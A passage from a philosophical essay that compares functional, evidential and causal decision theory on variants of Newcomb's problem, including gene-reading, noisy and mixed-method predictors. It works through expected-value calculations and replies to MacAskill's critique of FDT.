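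MacAskill reports that the intuition for one-boxing seems to him not to depend on the predictor's method, but several of his commenters disagree. One sees no point in one-boxing unless it is connected with the predictor's belief that she would one-box. Another would be worried about FDT if it recommended one box when the predictor goes by nationality. A third asks whether the predictor uses features that the agent can control by deciding, or features that she cannot, like being Scottish. These replies weaken the fourth step. People who first hear of Newcomb's problem learn only that the predictor is reliable, and may assume that he is somehow responding to them. If so, their preference for one box need not extend to a predictor who goes by nationality.

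### A gene the agent cannot observe

The objection is harder to answer if the agent doesn't know which group she is in. The LessWrong post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes such a case, in which a study has found a gene that most two-boxers have and one-boxers lack. Omega looks only at the agent's DNA, and puts the million in the opaque box if she does not have the gene.

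Suppose 99% of one-boxers lack the gene and 99% of two-boxers have it. An EDT agent who has not had her DNA tested faces the same figures as in the original problem, so she takes one box. An FDT agent's DNA would be the same whatever her decision function returned, so Δ is 0 and she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

The post's author points out that Omega only converts genes into money, and that removing it from the causal diagram would change nothing. The remaining problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion. The author expected most LessWrong readers to one-box and wondered how they could then justify smoking.

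One commenter saw no difference between reading a gene and reading a program's source code, and would one-box in both cases. Another thought the answer depends on how Omega knows what the gene does. If Omega has worked through the reasoning that the gene produces and found that it ends in two-boxing, its forecast depends on the agent's function, and she should one-box. If Omega has only a table of which genes go with which choices, its forecast does not depend on her function in this way.

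Nozick's 1969 essay contained a case of the second kind. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell it with a man called Joe, who knows his father was either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic work. Tom did not have the disease. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on this basis, since Joe's choice cannot affect who his father was.

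FDT's supporters can agree with Nozick about Joe, but they draw a different lesson from the example. As Schmidtz and Wright explain, Nozick holds that a probable connection between an act and a state of the world matters only if the act influences the state. An FDT agent also considers states that depend on her decision function. Joe's parentage doesn't depend on his decision function, and it still wouldn't if Omega tested his DNA and paid $1,000,000 to sons of Tom.

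### The tickle defence

Nozick noticed a weakness in his example. If Joe prefers academic life, this preference should be as good a sign of the disease as an academic career would be. He has the preference whichever career he picks, so choosing athletics gives him no reassurance.

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells developed this thought into the general form of the tickle defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out. Suppose that the gene affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what those are. She can then estimate her chance of having the gene before she chooses, and her choice tells her nothing more:

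P(gene | beliefs, desires and choice) = P(gene | beliefs and desires).

The box is equally likely to be full whichever option she considers, so an EDT agent takes both boxes too. Eells applied the same argument to the ordinary Newcomb problem. If he is right, EDT also two-boxes against a predictor who simulates the agent, and FDT is the only one of the three theories that one-boxes there. FDT would then recommend one box more often than its rivals do, which is not what MacAskill's objection suggests.

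However, the defence assumes that agents know a lot about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. David Lewis and John Pollock argued that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a decision theory should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know both without knowing how they produce her choice. Simon Huttegger found that EDT and CDT can still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how she decides. The genetic problem was designed with these gaps in self-knowledge in mind. The gene might make its carriers comfortable with decision theories whose names begin with C, or lead them to interpret genetic studies in a certain way. A carrier would then just find one argument better than another, without feeling anything like a craving. An EDT agent who can't detect such an influence still one-boxes,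 while an FDT agent takes both boxes.

### Who gets rich

MacAskill's objection about lost motivation is stronger here than in the nationality case. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if we judge decision theories by how well off their followers end up, EDT wins in the smoking lesion, because EDT agents are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. By the same reasoning, EDT agents would be richer than FDT agents in the genetic problem.

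Whether EDT agents really are richer depends on what the gene does. If it influences which decision theory people adopt, so that 99% of EDT agents lack it and 99% of FDT agents have it, EDT agents average $990,000 and FDT agents $11,000. An FDT agent who finds the opaque box empty has to say what CDT agents say in the original problem, that she was unlucky and that one-boxing would have left her with nothing.

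Now suppose that the gene affects only people who choose on impulse, and that half of all EDT agents and half of all FDT agents carry it. The EDT agents all take one box and average $500,000, while the FDT agents all take both and average $501,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the smoking lesion. Nobody smokes in a population of EDT agents, so smoking cannot correlate with the lesion there. An EDT agent who refrains because of the correlation must be relying, without knowing it, on statistics about people who decide differently from her.

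Demski's suggestion that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in some cases rests on a distinction between *evidential* and *functional* Newcomb problems, though he defines neither term. On the natural reading, a problem is evidential if the agent's act is news about the box, and functional if the contents of the box depend on her decision function. The cases so far then fall into four types, assuming that the tickle defence fails:

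| Problem | Evidential | Functional | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, opaque box | Yes | Yes | One box | One box |
| Simulation, transparent boxes | No | Yes | Two boxes | One box |
| Unobserved gene | Yes | No | One box | Two boxes |
| Known nationality | No | No | Two boxes | Two boxes |

MacAskill assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares want to one-box in all of these cases. But they argued from the start that some correlations with an act should not affect the choice, so they would want what the third row shows.

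Demski nevertheless concedes part of the objection. He also feels that FDT takes both boxes more often than one would like, and notes that formal models of similar theories do badly against Drescher's weak predictor. He thinks an account of dependence should fix this, but suggests first making sure the agent one-boxes against strong predictors and then looking for ways to extend this to weaker ones. The concession helps MacAskill less than it seems to, because Drescher's predictor reasons about the agent. The failure of those models is therefore no reason to one-box against someone who has only read her DNA.

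### When members of the group reason alike

The calculations for nationality assumed that the predictor's figures would have been the same whatever the agent's function returned. Demski doubts this always holds. Suppose the agent is Scottish, 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is connected with why she two-boxes. If she imagines one-boxing instead, she may also have to imagine those Scots one-boxing. The figures for Scotland would then have been different, though perhaps not by enough to change the forecast.

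The effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of the group that runs her decision function, and r the one-boxing rate among everybody else. The rate for the whole group is

- s + (1 − s) × r if the function returns one-boxing;
- (1 − s) × r if it returns two-boxing.

The difference is s, whatever r is. Suppose the predictor picks a past Scottish player at random and fills the box if that player took one box. The probability that the box is full equals the group's one-boxing rate, so Δ equals s, and the agent should one-box if s is above 0.1%. If s is 10% and the other Scots one-box 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $910,000 and two-boxing $811,000.

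The result is different if the predictor fills the box for every Scot whenever more than half of past Scottish players took one box. With s still at 10%:

| One-boxing rate among the others | Group rate if her function returns one-boxing | Group rate if it returns two-boxing | Δ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 81% | 0 | Two boxes |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 1 | One box |
| 20% | 28% | 18% | 0 | Two boxes |

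The people who share her function decide the forecast only if the others one-box between about 44% and 56% of the time. The jumps in Δ at those two rates come from the predictor's cut-off, unlike the arbitrary jumps that MacAskill finds in FDT itself. An agent who considers every rate equally likely has a Δ of about 0.11, so she should one-box, with an expected advantage of about $110,000.

In MacAskill's example, the agent knows that Scots tend to take one box. If 90% of them do, her decision function would have to account for at least 40 of those 90 percentage points for a different output to lower the rate to half. If it accounts for less, she should take both boxes.

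### Who shares the agent's function

Under the random-player rule, it is enough for 0.1% of the group to share her function. Scotland has roughly 5.5 million people, so if they had all played, that would be about 5,500 people. They would have to reach their choice by her reasoning, but they need not have heard of FDT, which Bentham's Bulldog says no academic decision theorist accepts.

They also have to be answering the same question. Suppose that the FDT agents among the past players all faced a predictor who simulated them. They one-boxed for that reason, and would have done so whatever their function returned for a predictor who goes by nationality. The predictor's figures include their choices, but those choices do not count towards s. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* notes this difficulty and suggests that the researchers could have told the people in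 the original study, falsely, that an earlier study existed. Their situation would then have matched the agent's. A commenter concluded that if nearly everyone in the study was bad at decision theory or had not heard the results, the agent can disregard them and take both boxes. She has to "listen" only to people with similar information and a similar way of deciding.

Demski's fairy tale can therefore be read in two ways. Its readers may have learned an argument from it, for example that one should never leave money behind for fear of a magician. If the agent and the other readers all decide by going through that argument, they run the same function, and all 10% count towards s. But the tale may only have made its readers impatient, and impatient people may take both boxes for many different reasons. In that case the tale is a common cause like the gene, and the agent should hold the other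 readers' choices fixed while she considers her own.

Elections raise the same issue. Gallow mentions the idea, from Arif Ahmed's introduction to the collection, that a voter who goes to the polls gains evidence that others like her are going too, and so that her candidate will win. For an EDT agent, "others like her" can include everyone whose turnout correlates with hers, perhaps because they live in the same sunny town. An FDT agent counts only those who reason as she does. If she votes only when it can help her candidate, there may be enough of them to change the result in a close race but too few in a safe one.

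The group can be as small as one person. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who checks only whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed, and says that FDT recommends two-boxing because this predictor does not run the agent's algorithm. That is right if the professor's choice only indicates what kind of department she studied in. But suppose she learned her whole argument about Newcomb's problem from him, he faced the same kind of predictor, and each of them follows the argument to its conclusion. Then the professor computed the same function she is computing now, and the predictor has copied his answer. Here s is 1, so Δ is 1 and she should one-box.

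Even a forecast from DNA can depend on the agent's function, if the function affects which gene Omega looks for. A commenter on the genetic problem showed this with agents who follow UDT, and an example with invented figures illustrates the idea. Suppose 30% of people have gene U, which makes them reason as the agent does. Another 20% have gene V, which makes them take both boxes on impulse, and everybody else takes one box. The agent knows that she has U and not V. Omega finds the gene most common among two-boxers and leaves the box empty for anyone who carries it.

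If her function returns two-boxing, U is the most common gene among two-boxers, so Omega looks for U and she gets $1,000. If it returns one-boxing, the only two-boxers are people with V, so Omega looks for V and she gets $1,000,000. Δ is 1, although her DNA is the same in both cases. If Omega had picked U at random from a list of human genes, her box would be empty whatever her function returned, and she should take the $1,000.

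## Predictors that are often wrong or rely only partly on the agent's reasoning

A simulation can contain mistakes, and a predictor who analyses an agent's reasoning may also look at her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how much dependence remains in such cases. The answer is simple for a simulator whose mistakes are random, but harder for most other predictors.

### How accurate a noisy simulator must be

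Suppose a predictor simulates the agent and gets the right answer with probability p, whichever choice her function returns. The opaque box is then full with probability p if the function returns one-boxing and 1 − p if it returns two-boxing, so

Δ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

She should one-box if Δ is larger than the sure $1,000 divided by the prize in the opaque box. For a prize of $1,000,000 that ratio is 0.001, so the simulator has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. If he is right 51% of the time, her expected winnings are $510,000 from one-boxing and $491,000 from two-boxing.

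The same bound was already known for EDT. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) averages the agent's probability that the forecast is right given that she takes the thousand and her probability that it is right given that she leaves it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand exactly when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million, so the threshold is 0.5005. Lewis wanted to show that a fellow prisoner who resembles the agent only slightly can still serve as a Newcomb predictor, though he would take the thousand however reliable the forecast was. An FDT agent can use his formula with the probabilities that the forecast would be right if her function returned each choice, which may differ from the probabilities conditional on her choice.

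The smaller the prize, the more accurate the predictor must be for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, the opaque box holds only $2,000 and the other box holds $1,000, so a noisy simulator must be right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, the expected value is $1,400 for one-boxing and $1,600 for two-boxing. If the prize is $1,000 or less, the agent has no reason to leave the other box, even if the predictor is perfect.

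Parfit's hitchhiker, who is asked to pay $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000, has a slightly lower threshold. If the driver is right with probability p about what her function returns,

- paying is worth −$1,000 × p − $1,000,000 × (1 − p);
- refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × p.

Paying is better when p exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. This threshold is lower than in Newcomb's problem because she pays only if the driver takes her. Near the threshold, he takes her about half the time, so being willing to pay costs her about $500 on average. The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the agent takes both boxes whenever she sees no million, because she then gives up the $1,000 only when the million is there.

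The difference is tiny at the usual stakes but grows as they fall:

| Prize, or value of being rescued | Accuracy needed in Newcomb's problem | Accuracy needed for the hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.05% | 50.03% |
| $100,000 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| $10,000 | 55% | 52.6% |
| $2,000 | 75% | 66.7% |

### High accuracy without dependence

The formula 2p − 1 assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor who always says "one box" is 99% accurate, but Δ is 0, so an FDT agent takes both boxes, as would an EDT agent. This predictor is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so Lewis's average is exactly 50%, just under the bound. Sjölander likewise counts a predictor as better than blind guessing only if he predicts two-boxing more often for people who two-box than for people who one-box. Under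 EDT, any such difference makes one-boxing the better choice if the prize is large enough.

A predictor with a poor record can also have a high Δ. Suppose he analyses each agent's reasoning but fills the box only when he is nearly certain that she will one-box. The box has a 30% chance of being full if her function returns one-boxing and a 1% chance if it returns two-boxing. In a population where 95% of people one-box, he is right only about a third of the time, but Δ is 0.29 and one-boxing is better by $289,000.

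Lewis's average is different for each of these predictors, but it can be the same for predictors that work in different ways. For example, a predictor that runs a noisy simulation and one that reads a gene the agent cannot observe in herself might each correctly predict 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Leaving the tickle defence aside, an EDT agent values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000 with either predictor. An FDT agent accepts those figures for the simulator, where Δ is 0.8. For the gene reader Δ is 0, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

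Philosophers often discuss Newcomb's problem with a predictor of about this quality. Neal finds no agreement on how accurate the predictor should be. Arif Ahmed, for example, calls a predictor who is right 90% of the time highly accurate, and an argument that Ahmed and Huw Price give for a 95% predictor would work just as well at 51%. Neal advises against assuming extreme reliability if we want to learn anything about practical decisions from the problem. But an FDT agent needs to know more about how a less accurate predictor works, because many crude methods can reach 90% accuracy and few can reach 99.99%.

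### Where the mistakes come from

Two predictors with the same accuracy can differ even if both simulate the agent. Suppose one predictor simulates the agent perfectly but misreads the result one time in 100. He is right 99% of the time and Δ is 0.98 for every agent, because the misreading doesn't depend on how the agent thinks.

Now suppose that the predictor always predicts the output of the agent's function correctly, but one time in 100 her hand slips and she does the opposite. He is again right 99% of the time about what she does, but Δ is 1 because the contents of the box always match her function's output. One-boxing is worth $1,000,010, since she gets an extra $1,000 when her hand slips, and two-boxing is worth $990. If her hand slipped half the time, he would be right about what she does only half the time, and Δ would still be 1.

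Yudkowsky and Soares use slips of this kind to criticise EDT. In their example, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she will then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 sees taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. An FDT agent takes the $100, because whether a ray hits her does not depend on what her function returns.

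#### A crude model

If the predictor's model omits something that some agents decide by, his mistakes are concentrated among those agents. Suppose that 80 out of 100 agents decide by considerations the model includes, and he always predicts them correctly. The other 20 decide by something the model omits, and his predictions about them are no better than a coin toss. He is right 90% of the time, like the noisy simulator, but Δ is 1 for the 80 agents and 0 for the 20. For an agent who has no idea which group she is in, Δ is 0.8.

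Neal points out that an agent facing a 90% predictor might reason that she may have some unusual characteristic, shared by fewer than one person in ten, that makes the predictor's success with other people irrelevant to her. At the usual stakes, she should one-box in the example unless she is at least 99.9% certain that she belongs to the 20. She should also consider whether the model already includes people who think they are exceptions.

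Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a partial dependence like 0.8 means anything beyond a statistical correlation. Suppose a person plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who is similar but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog understands the claim that the twin is 80% likely to cooperate if the person does, but not what further fact could determine how strongly the two algorithms are connected. The strength of the connection shouldn't depend on irrelevant similarities, such as whether the twins make similar jokes. It also can't be just the rate at which their decisions match, because that would make FDT a version of EDT.

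In the case of the 100 agents, 0.8 is the agent's probability that the model includes the considerations she decides by, not a measure of how similar the model is to her. For any particular agent, Δ is 0 or 1. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* handles partial dependence in this way. The agent estimates the probability that some process in the world matches her decision process. She assumes that with that probability the world responds to her choice as the match implies, and that otherwise it does not respond to her choice, as in CDT.

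This answer does not cover a model that includes all the agent's considerations but weighs them slightly differently. Suppose the agent two-boxes and asks what the model would have returned if her function had returned one-boxing. If she imagines that the argument for one-boxing is stronger than she had thought, the model would probably have returned one-boxing too. If she imagines that she cares less about a sure $1,000, the model might still have returned two-boxing, because its weights would not change with hers. The two suppositions give different values of Δ, and FDT does not specify which she should make. The objection seems to me unanswered in this case.

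#### An agent who chooses at random

Yudkowsky and Soares count an agent's own randomness, along with an imperfect model, among the things that weaken the link. But it matters which link we mean. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning programs on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's policy, which is her probability x of one-boxing. If his accuracy is p, he forecasts one-boxing with probability

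(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × x.

Each percentage point she adds to x therefore adds 2p − 1 percentage points to the chance of a full box. Suppose the reader is perfect, with p equal to 1, and the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. His forecast is then an independent fair coin toss, so he is right only half the time. But if she raised x from 50% to 100%, the chance of a full box would also rise from 50% to 100%. The forecast still depends just as much on her policy, even though her coin toss makes it less correlated with her act.

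In the same experiment, one-boxing is the best strategy when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and two-boxing is best when it is below. This matches the table's threshold for a prize ten times the sure amount. As in Aaronson's coin example, the agent never gains by mixing, because her expected payoff is linear in x.

Sjölander derives the general rule, which depends on how fast the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises as the agent becomes more likely to two-box. If this rate is always below the ratio of the sure amount to the prize, she should always two-box, and if it is always above, she should always one-box. She should mix only if the rate crosses the ratio at some probability of two-boxing between 0 and 1.

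A predictor who is too generous gives her a reason to mix. Suppose he runs two simulations, each with its own coin tosses, and fills the box if either of them one-boxes. With a $2,000 prize, an agent who always one-boxes gets $2,000. If she one-boxes 75% of the time, the box is empty only when both simulations two-box, which happens one time in 16. Her average is then

15/16 × $2,000 + ¼ × $1,000 = $2,125,

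which is the most that any policy can earn. With a $1,000,000 prize her best policy is to take both boxes only once in 2,000 games.

Lewis says in a note that if two prisoners are both likely to choose at random, neither's choice reliably predicts the other's, and under every theory they should take the thousand. This is correct if each has a coin whose odds she can't change. But if both use the same reasoning to set their coins' odds, then under FDT they should leave the thousand every time.

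### A predictor who mixes methods

Many real forecasts would draw partly on the agent's reasoning and partly on her traits. In the simplest case the predictor picks a method at random. With probability q he simulates her, and the simulation is right with probability r. Otherwise he reads a trait that does not depend on her function, and fills the box with some probability t. Then

- P₁ = q × r + (1 − q) × t
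- P₂ = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × t

The terms with t cancel, which leaves

Δ = q × (2r − 1).

If the predictor simulates one agent in ten and the simulation is right 90% of the time, Δ is 0.08, and one-boxing is better by $79,000. The trait's accuracy in predicting people's choices doesn't affect Δ, though it may account for most of the predictor's success.

As a result, a predictor can become more accurate while the case for one-boxing gets weaker. Suppose his simulation is right 60% of the time and the trait 95% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that the prize is $10,000:

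| Share of forecasts from the simulation | Overall accuracy | Δ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.20 | One box |
| 75% | 69% | 0.15 | One box |
| 25% | 86% | 0.05 | Two boxes |
| 0% | 95% | 0 | Two boxes |

The formula fails if the predictor combines his evidence instead of picking one method. Suppose he gives 40 points to the choice that his simulation returns and 60 to the choice that the trait suggests, and forecasts the choice with more points. His forecast always matches the trait, so Δ is 0, although 40% of the points depend on the agent's function. If he splits the 60 points equally between two traits, his forecast matches the simulation whenever the traits suggest different choices. Δ is 2r − 1 for an agent whose traits conflict and 0 for an agent whose traits agree. The agent therefore needs to know whether the weight he gives to her reasoning could change his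 forecast in her case, not just how large that weight is.

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that FDT can give different advice about two predictors whose forecasts always agree. One reads a gene, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong exactly when the agent's choice does not match her gene. According to the essay, FDT recommends taking two boxes against the gene reader and one box against the simulator. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that FDT recommends two boxes against both. If the simulation is wrong whenever the agent departs from her gene, it always predicts the choice the gene suggests, so her decision has no effect on the prediction.

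The reply is right if the simulation would have followed the gene whatever her function returned, because it would not then really be simulating her. But the two predictors' forecasts may have agreed only because none of the agents who played decided against her gene. In that case, a working simulation would have followed the decision of an agent who did, and Δ would be positive. FDT would then treat the two predictors differently, which seems less odd given that their forecasts about her would have differed if she had decided otherwise.

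### Not knowing the method

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the cases for one-boxing and two-boxing assume different Bayes nets, which are graphs of how the probabilities of some events depend on others. In their view, the two sides are recommending strategies for different games. An agent who knows how often a predictor is right but not how he makes his predictions therefore doesn't know which game she is playing.

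As before, let c be her probability that a 99% accurate forecast depends wholly on her function, so that her Δ is 0.98c. The formula is the same as for a predictor who mixes methods at random, but here the probability comes from her uncertainty rather than his randomizing. At the usual stakes, she should one-box if c is above about 0.1%. Few people could be 99.9% sure that a successful predictor was not modelling them, so in practice an FDT agent who knows nothing about the method one-boxes, just as an EDT agent does. With the $2,000 prize, she should one-box only if c is above about 51%.

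This makes the $1,000,000 version of the problem a poor way to show how FDT differs from EDT. Someone who is told only that the predictor is reliable should one-box under both theories, so her feeling that one-boxing is right is little evidence of whether dependence matters. The smaller prize would be more revealing, because plausible changes in her beliefs about the predictor's method change the recommendation.

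A long record does not always help her find out which method a predictor uses. If a simulator and a gene reader would each be right 90% of the time, then 900 correct forecasts out of 1,000 fit both equally well and leave c unchanged. *Pragmatic FDT* suggests randomised trials for such cases. Accuracy is evidence of dependence when a predictor who reads traits would be unlikely to achieve it. Suppose c starts at 1%, and she thinks that half of predictors who model people are 99% accurate, but only one in 1,000 of those who read traits is. Learning that this predictor is 99% accurate then raises c to about 83%, which is high enough for her to one-box even for $2,000.

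### The boxes in the attic

Carlsmith favours one-boxing but says he feels more drawn to two-boxing when the predictor is less impressive. In his example, the agent's long-dead great-grandfather, whose predictions were right 80% of the time, left the two boxes in the attic for her to open on her eighteenth birthday. When she finds them, she can see the thousand dollars through the glass. Carlsmith wonders how it could be rational for her to leave it there.

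EDT recommends one-boxing, as he notes, because one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. If the old man was right 80% of the time because he had worked out how his descendants would reason, Δ is 0.6, and FDT also recommends one-boxing. The fall in accuracy from 99% to 80% therefore can't justify the change in feeling, because accuracy would have to fall to almost 50% before the recommendation changed.

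But the story also changes what we are likely to assume about the method. If the great-grandfather died before the agent was born, he can't have scanned her brain or watched her choose, so he may have relied on family traits, which would give a Δ of 0. An agent who feels like taking both boxes in the attic may be responding to this. With a $2,000 prize, she would be right to take both unless she was at least 83% confident that he had modelled her reasoning. With a $1,000,000 prize, 0.17% confidence is enough to justify one-boxing.

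Carlsmith describes a similar shift in a case he takes from Drescher. Before facing the real boxes, the agent plays as many practice rounds as she likes with Monopoly money. Even when she changes her mind at the last moment or picks a box for a silly reason, the predictor is right every time. Carlsmith finds that after this it feels as if she decides what the box contains. The feeling is strongest when the forecast matches her choice whatever her reason for it, and weakens when the match holds only under certain conditions.

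A predictor who is right 80% of the time would probably do badly in the practice rounds, because people choose arbitrarily when nothing is at stake. He might still do well with real money, when most of them stop trying to fool him and compare the payoffs. Carlsmith thinks the agent should one-box if the predictions match her choices under the real incentives, even if they don't in the practice rounds. An FDT agent can agree, provided that the match comes from her reasoning about those incentives. If she has fooled the predictor ten times in a row with play money, she has learned little about how well he will predict her choice with real money, unless she plans to make that choice arbitrarily too.

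## Cases between a physical cause and a predictor

FDT holds a physical cause like the smoking lesion fixed and lets a simulator's forecast vary with the agent's decision. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates the two cases. Small steps lead from one to the other, and at some step FDT has to switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. He thinks any choice of step would be arbitrary.

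He describes two series of steps. Both begin with a physical state, S, which inclines people to one-box and also causes the money to be in the opaque box. At this stage nobody predicts anything, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In one series, S stays the same, but an agent now looks at S and fills the box if they see that S will make the player one-box. In the other, S gradually becomes more complicated and "agent-y" until it resembles a predictor.

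Unlike FDT, CDT and EDT don't have to switch recommendations between steps. CDT recommends taking two boxes at every step, because S has already settled the contents of the box. Leaving the tickle defence aside, EDT recommends taking one box at every step if S predicts choices equally well throughout and players can't observe S.

### An agent who looks at S

Suppose that S at first opens a hatch that drops the million into the box. Now suppose a guard replaces the hatch, with orders to put the money in whenever a lamp wired to S lights up. He doesn't know what the lamp means. His successor knows that the lamp is correlated with one-boxing, and the next guard is a neurologist who can explain how S affects the brain. MacAskill asks about guards who only partly understand the process. He infers that at some level of sophistication FDT will suddenly start to treat the guard as a predictor.

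But the box is full exactly when S is present, whichever guard is on duty. An agent who intervenes on the output of her decision function does not change S, so the lamp, the guard's action and the money also stay the same. Δ is therefore 0 for both the neurologist and the ignorant guard, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, puts this reply in terms of graphs. The guard would matter only if S were "logically downstream" of the agent's decision, and in the simplest graph S is upstream. Heighn agrees in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, part of an exchange on LessWrong with Bentham's Bulldog, who posts there as omnizoid. Omnizoid insists that the forecast depends on the player's decision, and Heighn answers that the guard "looks at the lesion, not at the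 brain".

An example that Bentham's Bulldog later used for another purpose supports Heighn. In this version of the smoking lesion, the lesion does no harm by itself. An algorithm checks whether a person has it, and if so damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Bentham's Bulldog uses the example against people who would rescue FDT by having the agent consider only what her choice suggests about the outputs of other algorithms. They would have to advise her not to smoke, which, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, is contrary to the spirit of FDT. On the graph, the algorithm's input is the lesion, which the agent's decision doesn't affect, so adding the algorithm makes no more difference than adding a guard, and she should still smoke.

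Heighn also mentions a variant in which the guard can infer the player's decision procedure from S. This could create dependence, depending on what the guard does next. Suppose the player knows that she has S and that everyone with S decides by the same procedure. When the lamp lights up, the guard works through that procedure and fills the box if it ends in one-boxing. If her procedure had ended in two-boxing, he would have left the box empty even though the lamp was lit, so Δ is 1. A machine doing the same calculation would create the same dependence. MacAskill's series therefore varies the wrong thing, because a mind in the causal chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for dependence.

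### Where the advice switches

We can still build a gradual series from the two guards. Suppose the guard works through the agent's procedure with probability q and otherwise obeys the lamp. The agent has S, so if her function returns one-boxing, the box is certain to be full. If it returns two-boxing, the box is full only when the guard obeys the lamp, which has probability 1 − q. Δ is therefore q.

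| Chance that the guard works through her procedure | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two boxes |
| 0.05% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | Two boxes |
| 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Either |
| 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $999,000 | One box |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $901,000 | One box |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |

The dependence grows smoothly, and the recommended act changes once, at the point where the two acts are worth the same, so an agent who slightly misjudges q near that point loses very little.

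Demski replies to MacAskill that every theory based on expected value has switches like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. The commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares this to choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one gradually falls. At some price the traveller changes hotels, although no single reduction was large. Another commenter imagines an agent who is unsure whether she faces a smoking lesion or a Newcomb problem. Her best act changes as the probability of the lesion rises.

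Demski adds that CDT's recommendation can switch when nothing changes for EDT. His example is a coin that determines which of two causal structures holds. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, an assistant watches the agent choose and only then fills the box or leaves it empty, making a mistake one time in 100. If it lands tails, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the box or left it empty. The agent doesn't know how the coin landed. Her choice matches the contents 99% of the time either way, so EDT always recommends one-boxing. CDT's recommendation depends on the probability of heads, because her choice affects the contents only if the coin lands heads. If that probability is 0.10%, CDT favors two-boxing by $20 in expected value, and if it is 0.11%, CDT favors one-boxing by $78.

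These replies show that a switch is not a defect in itself. But they work only if whatever causes the switch changes gradually, as the hotel's price does.

### If dependence is all or nothing

MacAskill's other series challenges that assumption. Suppose that a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't. Then, as S becomes more complicated, one version doesn't compute the function and the next, which differs by a few molecules, does. If the later version is 99% accurate, Δ jumps from 0 to 0.98, and one-boxing goes from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better. A mistake about which versions compute the function could therefore be very expensive. The hotel comparison doesn't cover this case, because such a small change to a room wouldn't make its price jump.

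Demski anticipates the difficulty by asking whether a tiny physical change could alter causal structure just as much, and it clearly can. If a wire ends a millimetre short of its contact, pressing a button does nothing. Once somebody bends the wire to close the gap, pressing the button may put $1,000,000 in the box, so CDT values pressing it much more highly. Nobody criticizes CDT for this, because anyone can press the button and check that bending the wire made a difference.

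A very large jump in Δ can be just as harmless. Suppose 10,000 considerations might settle an agent's choice, all equally likely as far as she knows. The first version of S responds to one of them, the next to two, and so on, and what S does about the box is otherwise independent of her decision. If S responds to a consideration just as her function does, each new version adds 0.0001 to her Δ, and one-boxing becomes better with the eleventh version. Now suppose she knows that consideration 4,000 will settle her choice. Her Δ is then 0 up to version 3,999 and 1 from version 4,000 onwards, because version 4,000 is the first to respond to the consideration that settles her choice.

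Making S more intelligent wouldn't have this effect by itself. Suppose S, who also influences the choice, is a hypnotist as intelligent as any predictor. S tosses a coin, fills the box if it lands heads, and then hypnotises the player to take one box after heads and both after tails. The contents match the choice almost every time, but the coin would have landed the same way whatever the player's function returned, so Δ is 0. For the series to end in a real predictor, S has to respond to the player's choice instead of imposing it.

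MacAskill's objection is strongest if the theory draws a line where no such difference exists. Death's appointment book is an example, since by stipulation it would have been right whatever the agent's algorithm returned. A series of cases could lead from a Death who runs a copy of the agent's algorithm to one who consults the book. On the strict reading of subjunctive dependence, Δ must drop from 1 to 0 somewhere in that series, although Death's forecast would have varied with the agent's choice in exactly the same way on both sides of the drop. The drop does seem arbitrary, and the broad reading avoids it because that reading depends only on whether the forecast would have varied.

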